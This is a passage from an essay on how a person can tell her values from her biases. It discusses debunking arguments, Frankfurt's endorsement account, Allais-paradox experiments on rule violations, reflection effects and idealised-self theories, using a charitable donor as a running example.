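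Moving away from whatever influenced her isn't a safe rule either. A pleasant town can seem dull to someone who has just seen pictures of Hawaii, and to correct for that, she would have to move her opinion of the town closer to her opinion of Hawaii. Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, studied corrections of this kind, which earlier research had largely overlooked.

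Wilson and Brekke's steps are useful to someone who already knows she doesn't want an influence. The donor hasn't decided whether her friend's request should count, and she hopes to find out from its history.

### The form of a debunking argument

A *debunking argument* uses the cause of a judgement as a reason to trust it less. The donor's would go like this:

1. Her conviction that a friend's request deserves $5 more came from being trained to please people.
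2. That training would have given her the conviction whether or not a friend's request deserves more.
3. So the conviction should carry little weight.

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) calls the first step the causal premise and the second the epistemic premise. He calls a process "off track" if it doesn't track the truth. Flipping a coin to decide what to believe is a clear example.

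Bayes's rule gives the same result. The training makes her conviction equally likely whether or not friends deserve more, so she can no longer count it as evidence that they do, though she has no new evidence that they don't.

The causal premise is hard to establish, because every belief has causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane remarks that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. A debunker has to show that someone holds a belief because of the suspect cause and not also for good reasons. Someone has suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, he may later have found good reasons for them, which a critic would have to answer.

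Kahane thinks that debunking matters most for judgements that rest on intuition alone, because nothing else supports them. The donor's belief that a bird's suffering matters would be one of these judgements.

The second premise is a normative assumption. If loyalty to friends matters, the donor's parents taught her something true, much as they taught her to add. If it doesn't, they passed on a prejudice. They would have praised her on the same occasions in either case, so a complete history of her childhood couldn't show whether she learned a truth or a prejudice.

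### The wish to punish

*Terminal Bias*, a 2012 LessWrong post, applies this kind of argument to the wish to see criminals punished. When two people deal with each other repeatedly and either can cheat, a good strategy is to cooperate until the other person cheats and then retaliate. Game theorists call this tit for tat, and the author thinks the human instinct for justice looks a lot like it. People may want to punish wrongdoers because retaliation discouraged cheating among their ancestors.

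The author then imagines a man called Dan, who kills his girlfriend. Psychologists have found that some murders result from poor self-control, and that a two-month course usually turns people like Dan into good citizens. The course costs a few thousand dollars, while prison would cost hundreds of thousands and a large part of Dan's life. (The author admits that such a course seems wildly impossible.)

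The author would send Dan on the course. On this view, punishment was only ever a way of preventing crime, and people now have a better one. But someone else may say that preventing crime was never her reason for wanting Dan punished. She thinks he deserves it, and that turning him into a pleasant neighbour doesn't make him answer for what he did. The author doesn't know what to say to her, and compares arguing with her to arguing with a rock.

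One commenter objects that prison might also deter other people from planning murders. We can rule this out by supposing that everyone else will believe Dan is in prison, whether or not he is. If she still wants him there, she seems to want punishment for its own sake, whatever its evolutionary history. Deterrence may explain why the wish to punish spread, but nobody need ever have wanted to punish for that reason. The man who took a job in finance once wanted money for the sake of freedom and later lost sight of that reason, whereas an early human who hit a thief may have wanted only to hit him.

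The author could accept all this and still say that the wish should not count, because it makes Dan suffer and helps nobody. That is a serious argument, but it is about suffering and what people deserve. It doesn't depend on where the wish came from, and would be just as strong if people had learnt to want punishment from a book.

The author is also troubled that the same reasoning seems to apply to love and friendship, which presumably spread because they helped people survive and reproduce. The author does not want to replace them with something more efficient. People who use contraception still want sex, and few would call that desire an error just because it evolved for reproduction. As a commenter points out, all preferences have a causal history, so having one can't make a preference a bias.

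The author eventually settles on treating values and biases as a continuum, on which a concern is more of a bias the more it sabotages the person's other concerns. The author thinks love usually doesn't do this. A commenter replies that they have lost career opportunities because of love and don't regret it. Calling Dan's lost years sabotage but the commenter's lost opportunities an acceptable loss requires already knowing how much love and punishment are worth.

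The host of an interview published by the Prindle Institute describes a similar worry. She sometimes wonders whether she hugs her son because she loves him or because seeing him has flooded her brain with oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. She doesn't have to choose between these explanations. If oxytocin is part of how parents love their children, it helps explain her love and gives her no reason to doubt it.

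### Trolleys and brain scans

Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have used debunking arguments to try to settle a dispute in moral philosophy. In one case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and the driver can switch it to a track where it will kill one. Most people think it is permissible for him to do so. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people think that would be wrong.

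Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas like these. Cases like the footbridge tended to involve areas associated with emotion, and cases like the switch tended to involve areas associated with reasoning. Greene suggested that people evolved a strong emotional reaction to hitting and pushing because humans have always been able to do both, while switches are too recent to trigger it. Singer argued that it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. Both concluded that people should distrust their intuition about the footbridge but could still trust the intuition that it is better to save more lives.

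Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replies that the brain scans contribute nothing to the argument. He first rejects three tempting ways of making them matter:

- One could say that emotions are unreliable, but many philosophers think that emotions are one of the ways in which people recognise what matters.
- One could say that emotional reactions are crude shortcuts. Psychologists can show that a shortcut in probability goes wrong because they know the correct answers, but people disagree about the correct answer to the footbridge case.
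- One could say that the reaction evolved for conditions that no longer exist. But the inclination to save more lives presumably has an evolutionary history too, and so does the ability to do mathematics.

Singer and Greene's better argument is that the footbridge intuition responds to how close and personal the killing is, and that this is morally irrelevant. Both accept that calling it irrelevant is a moral judgement, which no experiment could supply. Berker points out that once they have made that judgement, their argument is just as good without the evidence about emotions, evolution and brain scans.

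Their opponents can make the same kind of argument against them. Someone who trusts the footbridge intuition could say that people who would push the stranger fail to respond to something relevant, such as the fact that he is a separate person and not just a container of wellbeing. The two sides are then having the same argument they had before the brain-imaging studies.

Berker also doubts that people are responding to closeness. In a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in front of a trolley. Someone can save them by pushing the turntable round, but the turntable will hit and kill a bystander. This is about as close and personal as pushing the stranger, but Kamm thinks it is permissible. If the intuitions depend on some subtler difference, that difference may seem relevant once someone finds it.

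Berker does think neuroscience could suggest where to look for mistakes. If the same part of the brain became active whenever people made a certain logical error and whenever they had a certain moral intuition, it would be worth checking whether the intuition rested on that error. If it did, the error would be the reason to reject the intuition. If nobody could find a connection, he would be inclined to keep trusting the intuition.

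This leaves more room for psychology than Berker's title suggests. Someone who believes closeness is irrelevant may not know that it affects her judgements, and an experiment that varied only closeness could give her good reason to change her mind about the footbridge. But that experiment would not need a brain scanner, and it would not persuade someone who thinks closeness matters.

### Where the debunking stops

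Someone who dismisses a concern because of its origins may find that the same argument discredits concerns she wants to keep. Greene argues that people feel little for starving children far away because human ancestors never dealt with anyone so distant, and that this accident is an uncomfortable basis for defending a life of luxury. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why people care about the children next door. One could remove the inconsistency between caring about nearby children and feeling little for distant ones by caring about all children or none.

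He compares this to a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone complains that it is arbitrary to ignore the grass everywhere else. That is true, but if counting grass is pointless, the man shouldn't start counting all the grass in the world.

Evolution can explain concern for oneself just as easily, and also the belief that pain is bad. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, uses this point against Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, who had used evolution to argue against giving special weight to oneself and one's own. He says that if their argument works, people must also give up the belief that suffering is bad, and that if this belief can be defended, their argument against partiality fails.

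The donor faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If she dropped her concern for her friend just because it evolved, she would have to drop her concern for the birds too, since sympathy for suffering presumably also evolved.

Kahane concludes that evolutionary debunking must undermine all of people's beliefs about value, none of them, or some of them, and if only some, he expects a great many. He thinks it utterly implausible that philosophers can keep using it to discredit opposing views one at a time.

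Joshua May, in *Defending Moral Judgment*, doubts that explaining where moral beliefs come from can discredit so many of them. He argues that debunkers can identify an influence on moral belief that is plainly defective, or one that is substantial, but not both. The wording of a question is a defective influence, but its effects are too small to discredit a large class of beliefs. Quick emotional reactions are a main basis for many beliefs, but not all such reactions are defective. May's argument addresses attacks on morality as a whole. It doesn't rule out that a defective influence accounts for most of a single judgement, as it might for the donor's $50.

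Kahane points out that debunking arguments also make sense only if there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, an assumption debunkers usually overlook. Without such truths, there is nothing evolution could have caused us to get wrong. If the donor's values ultimately depend on what she cares about, evolution and upbringing are how she came to have values at all. She can still ask whether one concern conflicts with the rest of what she cares about, but its origin alone can't show that she is wrong to have it.

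### Rini's regress

In 2016 the philosopher Regina Rini argued that an attempt to discredit even a few selected moral judgements by their psychological origins can never be completed. She explained why to Marshall, in *Moral Disturbances*, using the claim that emotion distorts moral judgement. To defend that claim, a debunker needs examples in which emotion leads people away from the right thing to do. But the debunker's judgements about what is right in those examples also have psychological origins, which may be distorting too. Settling whether they are requires more moral judgements, which are open to the same question, and so on without end.

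Shang Long Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, replies with a case in which he thinks the regress stops. Experimenters have found that people judge one version of the trolley problem differently depending on which other version, if any, they read first. A debunker can argue that these judgements are unreliable, because the order in which someone reads about two acts makes no difference to whether they are wrong. (This assumes that the first case didn't teach people something relevant to the second.)

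Rini thinks that even this premise about order rests on moral judgements about particular acts. She compares it to testing whether a cat can recognise spiders, which requires a tester who can recognise them too. Yeo answers that the tester doesn't need this ability. Someone else puts a spider in one box and a ball of dust in another, and the tester doesn't know which is in which. If the cat pounces on each about half the time, it can't tell a spider from dust, whichever box the spider is in. The tester only has to assume that the spider stays in its box. Similarly, a debunker only has to assume that the right answer stays the same when the order changes, and Yeo thinks this is part of the concept of morality.

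He adds that if the premise did need support from particular judgements, the debunker could choose ones that order doesn't affect. One experiment found that order didn't affect people's judgements about pushing the stranger off the footbridge.

Yeo argues that even where the regress can't be stopped, it only weakens the debunking argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that new evidence raises the justification for the debunker's premise by 0.1. This lowers the justification for the target judgement by half as much, or 0.05. The judgements that support the premise are similar to the target, so they lose 70% of that amount, or 0.035. Even if all of that loss passes back to the premise, its justification still rises by 0.065. The gain disappears completely only if each of these effects is passed on at full strength.

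Yeo's reply is convincing for order effects because almost nobody thinks that the order of two stories changes what is right. The donor's friend is a harder case because a friend's request may deserve more than a stranger's. If it does, the right decision changes when a friend is the one asking, and the donor can't assume otherwise without assuming that friendship is irrelevant.

### When origins help

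Rini thinks that origins sometimes matter. She imagines someone whose ideal is to reason without emotion, like Mr Spock in *Star Trek*. If neuroscientists showed him that what he took for calm reasoning involved a great deal of emotion, he would have a good reason to distrust it. Someone who had never objected to emotion could reasonably ignore the same finding.

The chocolate buyer is in Spock's position because he already rejects the influence of a number he has just heard. If he learns that hearing 50 raised his offer from $30 to $40, he knows the direction and size of the effect and can correct for it without overshooting.

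Knowing where a concern came from can also help when the concern depends on a matter of fact. Yeo discusses an argument that sympathy is a poor guide to which things are in pain. People attribute less pain to members of other groups than to members of their own, and some feel sympathy for robots, even to the point of risking their lives for them. If the donor found that a picture of an oily toy bird would also have added $15 to her offer, she would have reason to doubt that the $15 reflected how much real birds suffer. She wouldn't have to decide how much their suffering is worth, but she would be assuming that she meant the extra money as a response to it.

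The $5 for her friend doesn't seem to depend on a factual mistake. If she already believes that a wish for approval shouldn't affect her giving, then she should offer $45 once she learns that the $5 came from such a wish. If she believes that friends have a special claim on her, the story about her parents explains only how she came to believe it.

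## Do people disown their biases when shown them?

The donor can drop the extra $5 once she has decided that a wish for approval shouldn't affect her giving. Perhaps such decisions are all she needs to tell her values from her biases. She could ask whether she approves of each concern's influence on her, and count the concern as a value if she does and a bias if she doesn't.

The proposal explains why the chocolate buyer's case seemed so easy, since nobody wants the price of a box of chocolates to depend on two digits. It also lets the donor judge herself by her own standards rather than an economist's. And researchers can test it by showing people their apparent mistakes and seeing whether they disown them. They have done this for more than fifty years and still disagree about how people respond.

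### Wanting to be moved

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of endorsement in 1971. He distinguished *first-order* desires, such as a desire for a drug, from *second-order* desires, which are about first-order ones. His unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels that something other than himself has made him do it. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to have it. Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person, but his distinction also applies to the donor, who wants to please her friend and may also want that desire to have no effect on what she gives.

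Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire. If the donor's wish to please conflicts with her wish to be impartial, it is hard to see why a third wish should settle the conflict just because it is about the other two. She might also have a fourth wish about the third, such as a wish to be less stern with herself about friendship.

Frankfurt thought a decisive commitment could end the series. He later compared making one to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column twice and got the same answer can reasonably stop. But repeated checking only catches careless slips. If she consistently carries digits wrongly, she will get the same wrong total every time. Similarly, a donor who has absorbed a mistaken idea of what she owes her friends may endorse it each time she reflects on it.

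Watson's own view was that authority comes from judging something to be good. He imagined a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. She can disown the urge without a second-order desire, because she sees nothing good in it. This is a better description of how people reject an impulse, but it doesn't help the donor much, because she was already worried about her judgements of what is good.

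### Guarding against oneself

Armstrong has a version that doesn't require asking anyone anything. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* returns to a buyer whose offers drift towards a number he has just heard. Suppose that in the morning the buyer predicts what he will offer in the afternoon, without taking the number into account. His prediction is bad because the number will affect his offer, but Armstrong suggests that it might still be a correct account of his values.

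The buyer may have left the number out only because he doesn't know about anchoring. Armstrong therefore adds a second stage, in which the buyer sometimes knows about the effect and can stop his later self from hearing a number. He does so whenever he knows about the effect and does nothing when he doesn't. So he now seems to oppose the influence and to have classed it as a bias himself.

Blocking his ears is still behaviour, so the impossibility theorem still applies. Someone could always maintain that the buyer values being close to the number he hears and is acting against his own values by blocking it out. Armstrong rules this out with the normative assumption that people have a model of their own values and that this model defines those values. The assumption is plausible for anchoring. But a woman brought up to think her ambitions selfish may ask a colleague to stop sending her job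 advertisements, and by the same test her ambition would be the bias.

People also change their minds about what to guard against. A comment on the post describes a philosopher who takes heroin and keeps revising his opinion about whether it is good for him, although the experience stays the same. The commenter suspects there may be no definite answer to whether some drives are values or biases. Armstrong replied that he thinks this is true in principle, but that people can make some good judgements in practice.

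### The Allais paradox

Economists have tried harder than anyone to find out what people disown. They have rules that many of them think any rational person should obey, and choices in which people reliably break those rules. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous of these choices in the early 1950s. Imagine drawing one ball from a bag of a hundred, with prizes that depend on the number drawn:

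| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C because a 10% chance of winning is barely worse than an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large.

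Within each pair, the last column (balls 12 to 100) pays the same whichever option a person takes. Without that column, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. The *sure-thing principle* requires people to ignore any outcomes that two options share, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* explains. So a person who prefers A should also prefer C.

The closely related *independence axiom* states the same requirement in terms of probabilities. If someone prefers one lottery to another, she should still prefer it after each is mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion. Here the first lottery is a certain $1 million and the second is a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Combining an 11% chance of playing each lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million gives A and B, and replacing that 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing gives C and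 D.

In expected utility theory, people choose the option with the highest average value to them. Let u(1) and u(5) be the values of $1 million and $5 million to someone, and let nothing be worth zero. If she prefers A to B, then

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1), and so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5)

If she prefers D to C, then 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1). No values for the two prizes can satisfy both.

Allais put choices of this kind to the statistician Leonard Savage at a conference in Paris in 1952, and Savage's answers violated a principle of his own theory. After thinking it over, he switched from D to C, and wrote in 1954 that by switching "I have corrected an error". Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) defend this as genuine reasoning, against Broome's doubts about whether people can reason their way into meeting the requirements of rationality.

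Allais didn't think there was an error to correct. Someone who chooses B and draws ball 11 has given up a certain million, while someone who chooses D and loses would very probably have lost anyway. Mongin (2017) stresses that Allais meant his paradox as a claim about what is reasonable, as well as evidence of what people do. Savage later changed his mind about his own choices, but that doesn't refute Allais. Savage had a theory to protect, so economists needed to ask people who had no stake in the answer.

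### Hearing the other side

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people Allais's choices, showed each of them an argument for the position they had not taken, and let them choose again. The most common response was still to break the principle.

That sample was tiny, and the prizes were imaginary. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two larger studies by Humphrey and Kruse that reached the same result. The first had 147 participants, who could win modest sums of real money. Those who had obeyed the sure-thing principle read Allais's argument for breaking it, and those who had broken it read Savage's argument for obeying it.

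Both arguments persuaded some readers. Of the 60 people who read Savage's, 32 switched to obeying the principle. Of the 87 who read Allais's, 31 switched to the pattern he defended and two to the reverse pattern, which corresponds to choosing B and C. The changes nearly cancelled out, with 60 people breaking the principle at first and 61 afterwards.

But the way they broke it changed. At first the violations were divided fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, but afterwards 50 people chose Allais's pattern and only 11 the reverse. Nobody has a good argument for the reverse, B and C, and most of the people who had chosen it gave it up when they saw Savage's reasoning. People seem to have dropped the choices they couldn't defend and kept, or taken up, the ones they could.

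This is encouraging for the endorsement proposal because reflection did remove something that looks like pure error. But it is also discouraging, because about a third of the people whose choices initially satisfied Savage's axiom agreed with Allais after reading a short passage, and some of them would presumably have endorsed the opposite if they had read something else.

### Choosing the rule first

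Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to keep the experimenter's arguments out of it. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any lotteries. The six rules were these:

- *Dominance*: choose a lottery if it gives a better chance of exceeding every sum.
- *Transitivity*: choosing A over B and B over C means choosing A over C.
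- *Irrelevant alternatives*: choosing A from A, B and C means still choosing A when C is unavailable.
- *Independence*: the axiom that Allais's pattern breaks.
- *Branch independence*: if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing that part in both with something else should not change the choice.
- *Consistency*: choosing A over B once means choosing it every time.

Participants saw each rule as a diagram of coloured circles, with a short explanation in words. They could let the rule determine a later choice or make it themselves, with real prizes of up to $30 at stake. They also saw a reversed version of each rule. Under reversed transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C must choose C over A. Someone who simply liked rules, or wanted to please the experimenter, would accept the reversed rules too.

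Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had chosen and their lottery choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Chose the rule | Chose its reverse | Broke it after choosing it | Conflicts where they changed their choices | Conflicts where they dropped the rule | Conflicts they left alone |
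|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 9% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Consistency | 85% | 5% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts, dropped the rule in 13%, and left 37% unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of these choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

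The reversed rules fared worse. In 124 conflicts with them, participants dropped the rule 35% of the time and changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time. The second rate varied by reversed rule: 0% for transitivity, 14% for irrelevant alternatives, 24% for independence, 25% for branch independence, 43% for consistency and 44% for dominance. Some of these rates are based on very few cases, such as seven for consistency.

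Approving of a rule didn't help people follow it. People who had chosen a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't chosen it, a difference that could be due to chance. So the donor shouldn't assume that her cheques already reflect the principles she would endorse.

The unresolved conflicts are harder to interpret. Tiredness may explain some of them, since participants left 31% unresolved the first time they faced a conflict with a given rule and 40% the last time. In a version where it cost $1 to make one's own choice, the figures were 33% and 65%. Nielsen and Rehbeck also accept that a person may sensibly keep both a general rule and a choice that breaks it, just as someone can believe in punctuality and still stop to help a stranger.

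### Correcting a mistake or obeying a rule

A student who changes her choice to fit a rule may have seen her mistake, or she may just be deferring to the rule because it looks official and she has already clicked on it. The reversed rules help tell these apart, because nobody should see a mistake in breaking an absurd rule.

People were no more likely to revise their choices to fit the independence axiom than to fit its reverse in a second experiment, which Nielsen and Rehbeck ran online with 500 people and only those two rules of interest. When their choices conflicted with either rule, people changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to less attentive participants. But people who did poorly on a set of trick reasoning questions were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom, doing so in 36% of cases and dropping the axiom in 17%.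 Those who did well were about as likely to drop the axiom as to obey it. If changing one's choice were a sign of insight, one would expect those who did well to side with the axiom more often.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory results rule by rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck had pooled all the conflicts, which gave more weight to rules with more lotteries and to people with more violations. After adjusting for this as far as they could, Bayle and colleagues found that people corrected violations of the real rule reliably more often than violations of its reverse for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

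They then ran a new experiment with 451 people online, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. The main result held but was much weaker. People who had chosen the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reverse rule. By the same measure, the original laboratory figures were about 71% and 17%. Of the new participants, 78% chose the rule and 51% chose its reverse. At least 29% must therefore have chosen both, although the two rules give opposite instructions, so their endorsement of either one means little.

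Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who break the independence axiom are rejecting it, but also that the axiom may be too complicated for people to notice when they have broken it. These explanations conflict, because a person has to understand a rule before she can reject it, and we can't tell from the revisions which is right. For some of the other rules, so few people chose reversed consistency that the comparison could hardly have detected a difference, so the lack of a reliable one means little.

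### When breaking the rule has a point

Critics of Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, including Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues, argued that it made the rules look better than they are, because any rule looks sensible beside its absurd reverse and coloured circles don't show why someone might want an exception.

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) therefore removed the reversed rules and called the remaining ones "choice assistants". They let all 237 participants reconsider everything, whether or not they had contradicted themselves. The researchers also selected lotteries in which breaking a rule might spare a person regret.

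In one of them, a number from 1 to 100 decides the prize. The first lottery pays €30 on 20 numbers and €9 on 42, and the second pays €30 on 20 numbers and €9 on 38. The first is plainly better by the dominance rule. But the two lotteries pay €30 on different numbers. If a person takes the first lottery, there are 20 numbers on which she gets nothing and learns that the second would have paid €30. If she takes the second, she can miss out on at most €21. Someone who hates near misses could understand all this and still prefer the second lottery.

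Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person ultimately endorsed the rule and corrected her choices, and as intentional if she ultimately declined the rule and kept breaking it. About a quarter of the cases fit one of these definitions, and roughly 70% of those were intentional.

| Rule | Chose it (Nielsen and Rehbeck) | Chose it (Herweg and colleagues) | Intentional share of clear violations | The same, only for people who chose the rule at first |
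|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 85% | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 40% | 91% | 63% |

(The two consistency rules differ. Herweg and colleagues' version requires people to treat lotteries with the same chances of the same prizes alike, even if the prizes fall on different numbers.)

The last two columns explain part of the dispute. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at revisions by people who had chosen a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data to people who had chosen the rule, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. People who never liked a rule are the most likely to break it on purpose, so leaving them out makes violations look more like mistakes. Even so, Herweg and colleagues' participants corrected themselves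 less readily than Nielsen and Rehbeck's, perhaps because of the different presentation.

Their categories also have a weakness, because someone who declined a rule, broke it and then clicked through the last stage without thinking would count as breaking it intentionally. In 90% of cases, participants ended with the same opinion of a rule as they started with. Herweg and colleagues answer that people had changed their minds about the rule in 29% of the intentional violations, compared with 3% of the mistakes. This shows that some people did reconsider, but in the other 71% of those violations they may not have reconsidered anything.

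Presentation affected the choices as well as the rules. Over half of the participants broke the dominance rule at least once when they could see how much each number paid. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, in order of size, and none of them broke it. The better lottery is easier to spot in the lists, so the earlier violations may have been mistakes. But people also can't see from the lists what they would have won by choosing differently, so the new format may have removed a real reason for the earlier choices. For the other three rules, most of the clear violations were intentional in this format too.

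*The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, a 2023 conference abstract, describes a very similar experiment. It also reports that people chose the rules less often than in Ohio, and that more of those who broke a rule rejected the rule than corrected themselves. The abstract is probably an early account of the same study, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Without mentioning any rules, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked people about imaginary retirement investments, presenting what was in effect the same decision in more than one way, and then showed them where their answers conflicted. On average, people revised their answers in the direction of expected utility theory, except in a case involving regret. This matters for financial advice because an adviser who works out how much risk a client will accept from her first answers may get a different figure from the one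 she would settle on.

### Where the experiments disagree

Nielsen and Rehbeck, Bayle and colleagues, and Herweg and colleagues all found that people who approve of a rule break it about as often as people who don't. In the first two studies, people seem to want to obey transitivity, but Herweg and colleagues classed nearly three-quarters of the clear violations as intentional. Findings on independence also differ. Benjamin and colleagues' participants moved towards it when they saw their conflicting answers, but Humphrey and Kruse's participants, as a group, didn't move when they read the arguments.

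Much of this would make sense if people correct a violation when they can't think of a reason for it. Few people could defend choosing B and C in Allais's problem, or changing their minds between two lotteries because a third became unavailable. But they can give reasons for choices that offer certainty or avoid regret, and they tend to keep those choices, especially when the experimenter has shown them the reason.

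If so, whether a person disowns an influence depends on which reasons she has come across. The donor who gives $50 however many birds are at stake might reject that flat amount after reading that each bird matters equally, or defend it after reading that a gift is a fair share rather than a price.

### Whether reflection changes the answer

The proposal treats reflection as a way to find out what a person already values. But reflection may change those values, or at least what she says they are.

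In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The ratings of those who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for those who gave reasons. Wilson and Schooler thought people noticed whatever was easiest to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam was, and then adjusted their opinion to match. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons for choosing courses were less likely to pick the ones that earlier students had rated highly.

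An expert's disagreement doesn't show that a student is wrong about her own taste. A 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues avoids this problem by using students' own later opinions. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first explained their preferences chose different kinds of poster from the others. A few weeks later, they were less pleased with their choices than the others were. This is better evidence that giving reasons led them to choose worse, though it assumes that people judge a poster better after living with it.

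Later work suggests that the effect depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic reported in 2000 that giving reasons made people worse at judging the appeal of advertisements, as Wilson and Schooler would expect, but better at estimating factual quantities. Analysis seems to help when a problem has steps that a person can check. Allais's problem is only partly of this kind, since a person can check that the last column is the same within each pair but can't calculate how much a certainty should matter to her.

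Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study of philosophers found little evidence that years of practice in reflection help. Even philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were just as susceptible to the order and wording of the scenarios.

An earlier experiment by the same pair, published in 2012, is more worrying for the endorsement proposal. Philosophers judged several moral cases and then said whether they accepted the general principles behind them. The order of the cases affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's, and it also affected which principles they went on to endorse. Hardly any of them would approve of choosing a moral principle because of the order in which they had read the cases. Yet if a psychologist had then asked them which of their judgements they disowned, they would have used those principles to answer.

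A person who tells her values from her biases by asking which concerns she endorses has to assume that she is less biased about a concern when she reflects on it than when she chooses. She also has to assume that how she is asked doesn't decide her answer.

The donor can test the second assumption. Her friend could show her the two $50 offers with the argument for counting every bird one evening, and with the argument for a fair share on another. He could also start with the principles one time and with the cheques the next. If her verdict follows whichever argument she heard last, she hasn't yet endorsed anything. If it stays the same, his way of asking probably isn't producing it. But she would be testing her reflection only with more reflection, and the charity appeals that influenced her cheques may have influenced her reflection too.

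## Would a better-informed self settle the question, and is there always an answer?

The donor's verdict may depend on which argument her friend showed her last, so she might want something more reliable than her own judgment on a particular evening. An obvious candidate is the judgment of an improved version of her, who knows the relevant facts and thinks clearly about them. Philosophers call this proposal *idealisation*. It counts a concern as a value if the improved donor would still have it and as a bias if she wouldn't.

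The proposal works well when a concern depends on a mistake. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is really an unconscious robot, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Another of Carlsmith's examples, Betty, is more like the donor. She feels passionately about a cause because she wants to impress a friend, and she would drop it if she realised this.

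### Four ways to improve a person

Theories of this kind differ over what has to improve. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly brought the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. Someone who has feared dogs since one bit him as a child would keep reminding himself how rarely dogs bite, and his fear might fade as a conditioned reflex does. Brandt accepted that some desires with a bad history would survive, and counted those as rational.

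Peter Railton (1986) took a person's good to be what her informed self would want her actual self to want or pursue, which may differ from what the informed self would want for herself. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

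David Lewis (1989) held that to value something is to desire to desire it. On this view, Frankfurt's unwilling addict doesn't value his drug, because he desires it without wanting to desire it. Lewis held that something is a value if people would value it once they had imagined it as fully as they could.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had a practical purpose. They wanted to arrange choices, such as the layout of a cafeteria, so that people do better by their own standards. According to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they call a decision bad if the person would have decided differently with the improvements in the last row of this table:

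| Account | What improves | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | She faces the facts repeatedly and vividly | Which desires she still has |
| Railton | She knows everything about herself and her situation and reasons without error | What she would want her actual self to want |
| Lewis | She imagines the thing as fully as possible | What she would desire to desire |
| Sunstein and Thaler | She has full attention and information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control | What she would choose |

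Suppose the donor watches the film of 200,000 dying birds every evening for a month, until the whole flock is as vivid to her as the one oiled bird in the charity's picture. She still doesn't want to give more than $50. Her indifference to the number has survived Brandt's procedure, so by his test it isn't irrational. But the film has also made her ashamed of it, and the better she imagines the flock, the more strongly she wishes that her concern grew with the number of birds. By Lewis's test she values saving more birds, and her indifference is a failure to want what she values.

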